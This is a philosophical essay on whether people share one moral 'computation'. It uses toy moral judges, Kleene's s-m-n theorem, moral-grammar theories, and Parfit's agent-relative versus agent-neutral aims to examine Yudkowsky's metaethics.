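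Another commenter objected that psychopaths and other people don't form two distinct groups, and asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. Whether a pill is a cure depends on which differences we regard as defects. Yudkowsky could answer that the person's own choice settles this, but it can do so only if we know why they make it. Suppose Carla would take the psychopath pill because guilt keeps her awake at night, and Dina would take it because she now believes that concern for others is a prejudice. Dina's choice expresses a moral view. Carla may still think she ought to care about other people, and only want relief from the guilt.

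## Are upbringing and self-interest part of the program or of its input?

Suppose Dina's parents raised her to think that concern for others is a prejudice. We could say that she runs a different moral program from ours, or that she runs the same program with different input from her childhood. Both descriptions fit everything Dina does. If people share a morality when they run the same program, we need a reason to prefer one description before we can say whether Dina shares ours.

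### Moving the line

A fourth toy judge, the Learner, shows how this choice arises. It has two inputs, a case and a number *p*, which is the penalty it learned in childhood for using a victim. It permits an act if *s* − *k* − *pu* is above zero. (As before, *pu* is zero when *u* is 0.) Tess's community taught her a penalty of 1,000, and Jonas's taught him an infinite one. If killing one person as a means would save 1,002 people, Tess permits it and Jonas forbids it.

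On this description, Tess and Jonas run the same program on different data. But Tess's verdicts exactly match the Price judge's, and Jonas's match the Infinite-price judge's. Those two judges have so far counted as different programs.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that we can always move an input into the program like this. According to his s-m-n theorem, there is a mechanical procedure, *s*, that takes any program L with two inputs, and a value *a* for the first input, and returns a program with only one input. For every *c*,

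[*s*(L, *a*)](*c*) = L(*a*, *c*).

The procedure only edits text. To build in Tess's price, it replaces *p* with 1,000 in the Learner judge's definition, which turns it into the Price judge. (The *m* and *n* in the theorem's name are the number of inputs built in and the number left over, both 1 here.)

We can also move the line the other way, with a universal machine. In 1936, Turing described a machine U that takes the text of any program P, along with an input *c*, and does whatever P would do:

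U(P, *c*) = P(*c*).

Similarly, a laptop can play chess or calculate wages depending on which program we load. Anything we regard as someone's moral program can therefore count as data for U.

| Program | Input | Do Tess and Jonas run the same program? |
|---|---|---|
| U | the Learner judge's definition, the price and the case | yes |
| Learner judge | the price and the case | yes |
| Price judge or Infinite-price judge | the case | no |

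Even extensional sameness depends on where we draw the line between program and input, although moving that line changes none of Tess's or Jonas's verdicts in the table. If an input consists of an upbringing and a case, Tess and Jonas compute the same function, because Tess would judge as Jonas does if she had grown up as he did. They compute different functions if an input is only a case.

The claim that all humans share one moral computation is trivially true if the computation is U, but then the Inverted judge and the paperclip maximizer share it too. If the computation includes everything a person has learned, the claim is false, since no two people have had the same childhood. Looking inside the mind may not settle where the program ends and its input begins. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and when a brain learns, it changes some of the same connections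 that it later uses to judge.

### What moral grammar would rule out

The claim that two judges share a program is informative only if the program limits what different inputs can make it do. U has no such limit, because for any judge, some input will make U behave like that judge. The Learner judge is limited because, whatever its upbringing, it permits acts that save more people than they kill and don't use a victim. Everyone who runs it will therefore agree about those acts, and no upbringing could turn it into the Inverted judge.

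Chomsky and other linguists proposed a theory of language with limits of this kind. In this theory, children are born with principles that hold for all languages and with parameters that each have a few possible settings. Hearing a particular language fixes the settings. John Rawls suggested that our sense of justice might resemble our sense of grammar, and Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail developed the comparison. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) proposes that all humans have the same moral principles and that each culture creates its own exceptions by adjusting parameters. As with grammar, people may follow these principles without being able to state them.

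The parameters make a language easier to learn because they restrict which languages are possible. Parameters would also make a theory of moral grammar testable. Twenty moral parameters with two settings each would allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, moralities, and a single society with a morality outside that set would refute the theory.

Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. Hauser and colleagues compare communities that expect a woman's relatives to kill her if her husband catches her in adultery with the American South, where people once expected the husband to do it. They suggest that these cultures differ in how they think someone should right a wrong. But unless the theory specifies which exceptions a culture could make, "killing is forbidden, apart from the exceptions a culture makes" fits every possible rule about killing, and the parameter plays the same role as the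 text we load into U. Hauser and colleagues leave open whether morality has parameters, and say that their analogy needs only some universal computations that limit how far cultures can vary.

They also suggest that moral judgment is separate from emotion. On the stronger version of their view, emotions follow from moral judgments and don't help produce them, so people who lost their emotional responses would still judge normally, though they might behave badly. The patients with ventromedial damage count against this, since they approved of smothering the baby and similar acts more often than other people.

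The evidence for moral parameters is thin. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, reviewed the research and found little sign that moral judgments follow the principles-and-parameters model, although they thought children learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for it somehow. Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, prefers a model in which innate biases make some norms more likely to catch on. He doubts that moral norms are hard enough to learn to require a fixed set of options. Harman answered that people seem to follow some principles that nobody teaches them, such as that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

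If Sripada is right, a shared program makes certain norms common without ruling any out. He and the philosopher Stephen Stich also proposed that people have an innate mechanism that identifies the norms of their community and motivates them to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that every culture seems to have norms but their content varies, which such a mechanism would explain. Two people who shared only this mechanism could disagree about almost anything.

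The idea of a universal moral grammar still has defenders. Mahlmann (2023), in *Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, cites findings that children apply normative principles before they can speak. These findings are evidence about where moral development starts, but a strong enough upbringing might override those principles.

Even if the theory were true, it wouldn't give Yudkowsky the shared subject matter that Bob and Sally need. Italian speakers can leave out the grammatical subject and say "piove" ("is raining"), while English speakers have to say "it's raining". They don't disagree about whether sentences need subjects, because each is right about a different language. If Bob's and Sally's moralities differ in one parameter, perhaps each is likewise right about a different morality, as Chappell objected. Harman, a leading moral relativist and an early defender of the comparison with language,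 accepted a conclusion of this kind.

### What a mind still looks up

Drawing the line between program and input at birth counts too much as input. If the program were whatever we are born with, and everything that happens to us later were input, the pill that makes Yudkowsky want to kill people would only be more input to his original program, and he would have the same morality after taking it. Some psychologists also think that children acquire from their culture the mechanisms they use to learn norms, in which case even the part of the program that learns norms would be incomplete at birth.

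A better test is which facts a mind still looks up when it makes a judgment. British drivers keep to the right in France and think French drivers should keep to the left in Britain, so they treat the local rule as an input. But most people who oppose torture think it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it.

The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Larry Nucci asked children questions like this, describing an act and asking whether it would be all right if the teacher or the school's rules allowed it. Children typically said that hitting someone would still be wrong, but that breaking a dress code would be fine. Later studies have cast doubt on the idea that norms divide neatly into these two kinds, but we can still ask one person the question about one rule.

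We could ask Tess whether Jonas's community is right to forbid the killing that would save 1,002 people. If she says it is right for them because they were taught that no number of lives justifies a killing, she treats upbringing as an input. If she says they are letting 1,002 people die for no good reason, the number of lives she requires to justify a killing is part of her program. Her childhood explains how she came to require that number, but she doesn't consult her childhood when she judges. By this test, Tess and Jonas have different moralities if each would judge the other's community by their own standard, even though the same kind of learning produced both moralities.

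Upbringing also teaches people facts, which usually belong with the input. Suppose Jonas forbids a transplant from a willing donor only because his school taught him that donors always die. He would change his verdict if he learned that most survive, so he was applying the same rule as Tess all along. The test is less decisive when people don't know what they would say about an imagined childhood, or when their answers change from day to day.

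### Culture inside "right"

When Toby Ord asked where a person's moral question comes from, Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation* that it is "causally generated by evolutionary psychology and memetic history". Memetic history is the spread of ideas from person to person, so culture has already partly shaped the question by the time someone starts to wonder what is right.

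*The Meaning of Right* explains the same step with the word "sexy". We can treat "sexy" as a function with two inputs, an admirer and the person admired, or we can build in one admirer's taste and get a function with one input. The essay treats "right" as a one-input function of this kind, and Kleene's procedure turns the two-input kind into the one-input kind.

He has a good reason for building culture in. If it remained an input, slavery would become right in any society that came to approve of it, just as killing would become right for someone who had taken the pill. Building culture in also gives Tess and Jonas each a definite verdict on a killing, but Tess's "right" and Jonas's "right" then contain different things and may be different functions. If culture stays an input, they share a function, but it has no verdict on the killing until we specify a culture.

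Convergence could provide both. Yudkowsky says that the ancient Greeks and modern people share a moral frame of reference that the paperclip maximizer lacks. Their cultures differed from ours, so what we share with them must come from human nature or from conclusions that both sides would eventually reach. He thinks there is "much cause to hope" for such convergence, because humans have similar minds and are drawn to symmetry and simplicity in moral arguments. One reader imagined someone born in 1800 who travels to the present and hears the modern case against slavery. If that case would persuade the traveler, the traveler's upbringing only supplied a worse first approximation to the same morality. If nothing could persuade the traveler, culture made a lasting difference to the function. Which case holds for most people is an empirical question that we can't answer by choosing where to draw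 the line between program and input.

### Same code, opposed aims

Two people can also have identical programs and want opposite things. Hugo and Ingrid are egoists who each run the program "promote my own welfare", with the same text and in the same steps. If there is only one inheritance, each wants all of it for themselves.

The word "my" picks out whoever is running the program. Similarly, two copies of a program that displays the name of its computer will display different names on different machines. To describe this precisely, we need two types of function:

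- V(*w*) takes a world *w* and returns a value.
- *v*(*a*, *w*) takes an agent *a* and a world *w* and returns a value.

Hugo and Ingrid share a function of the second type, in which *v*(*a*, *w*) is *a*'s welfare in *w*. A utilitarian uses a function of the first type, in which V(*w*) is the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose Hugo and Ingrid are the only people affected, and there are three ways to divide the inheritance.

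| World | *v*(Hugo, *w*) | *v*(Ingrid, *w*) | V(*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Hugo ranks A first and C last, while Ingrid ranks C first and A last. Two utilitarians in their place would both choose B.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral and egoism is agent-relative. (So are the consequentialist rankings that vary from person to person.)

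Hugo and Ingrid may also agree about every act. Suppose both believe that everyone ought to promote their own welfare. Both then think that Hugo ought to bring about A and that Ingrid ought to bring about C. As long as each case specifies who is acting, they give the same verdict on every possible case. They could also respond to every argument alike, and so meet all four criteria of sameness while still opposing each other over what should happen. If we instead build the agent into the program, as we did with Tess's price, Hugo runs *v*(Hugo, *w*) and Ingrid runs *v*(Ingrid, *w*). They then fail even the test of actual-case agreement as soon as they rank these three worlds.

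People can also share an aim without sharing a program. Hugo's butler, Emil, runs the program "promote Hugo's welfare". He ranks the three worlds as Hugo does, but he thinks Ingrid ought to bring about A. Hugo, as a consistent egoist, denies this.

### My child and my people

Self-reference isn't always selfish, as in Parfit's example of parents who each give priority to their own children. Suppose each of two parents can either give their own child a benefit of 2 or give the other's child a benefit of 5. Whatever the other parent does, a parent's own child gets 2 more if that parent chooses the first option. But each child gets only 2 if both parents choose the first option, and 5 if both choose the second. Parfit calls a theory that recommends the first option "directly collectively self-defeating", because everyone achieves their aims less well when everyone successfully follows it.

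Having the same program could help these parents. If each knows that the other will reason in exactly the same way, functional decision theory recommends that both help the other's child. But they would still lack a common aim. If a single extra benefit could go to either child, and neither parent could offer anything in exchange, they would disagree about which child should get it.

Yudkowsky's moral question also refers to the person asking it. One version begins, "What will save my friends, and my people, from getting hurt?" Soldiers on opposite sides of a war can both ask this. Once we build the speaker into the question, "my people" refers to a different group for each soldier, and an action that saves one group may destroy the other.

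Other parts of his account are impartial. In *The Meaning of Right*, three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky holds that fairness means a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks. This rule doesn't mention anyone in particular, so all three would have the same aim if they accepted it. He allows that politics and game theory might settle such a dispute without violence, but he doesn't regard that as agreement on values. If the psychopath takes a third only because the other two would otherwise fight for their shares, the three have reached a deal, but the psychopath still wants the whole pie.
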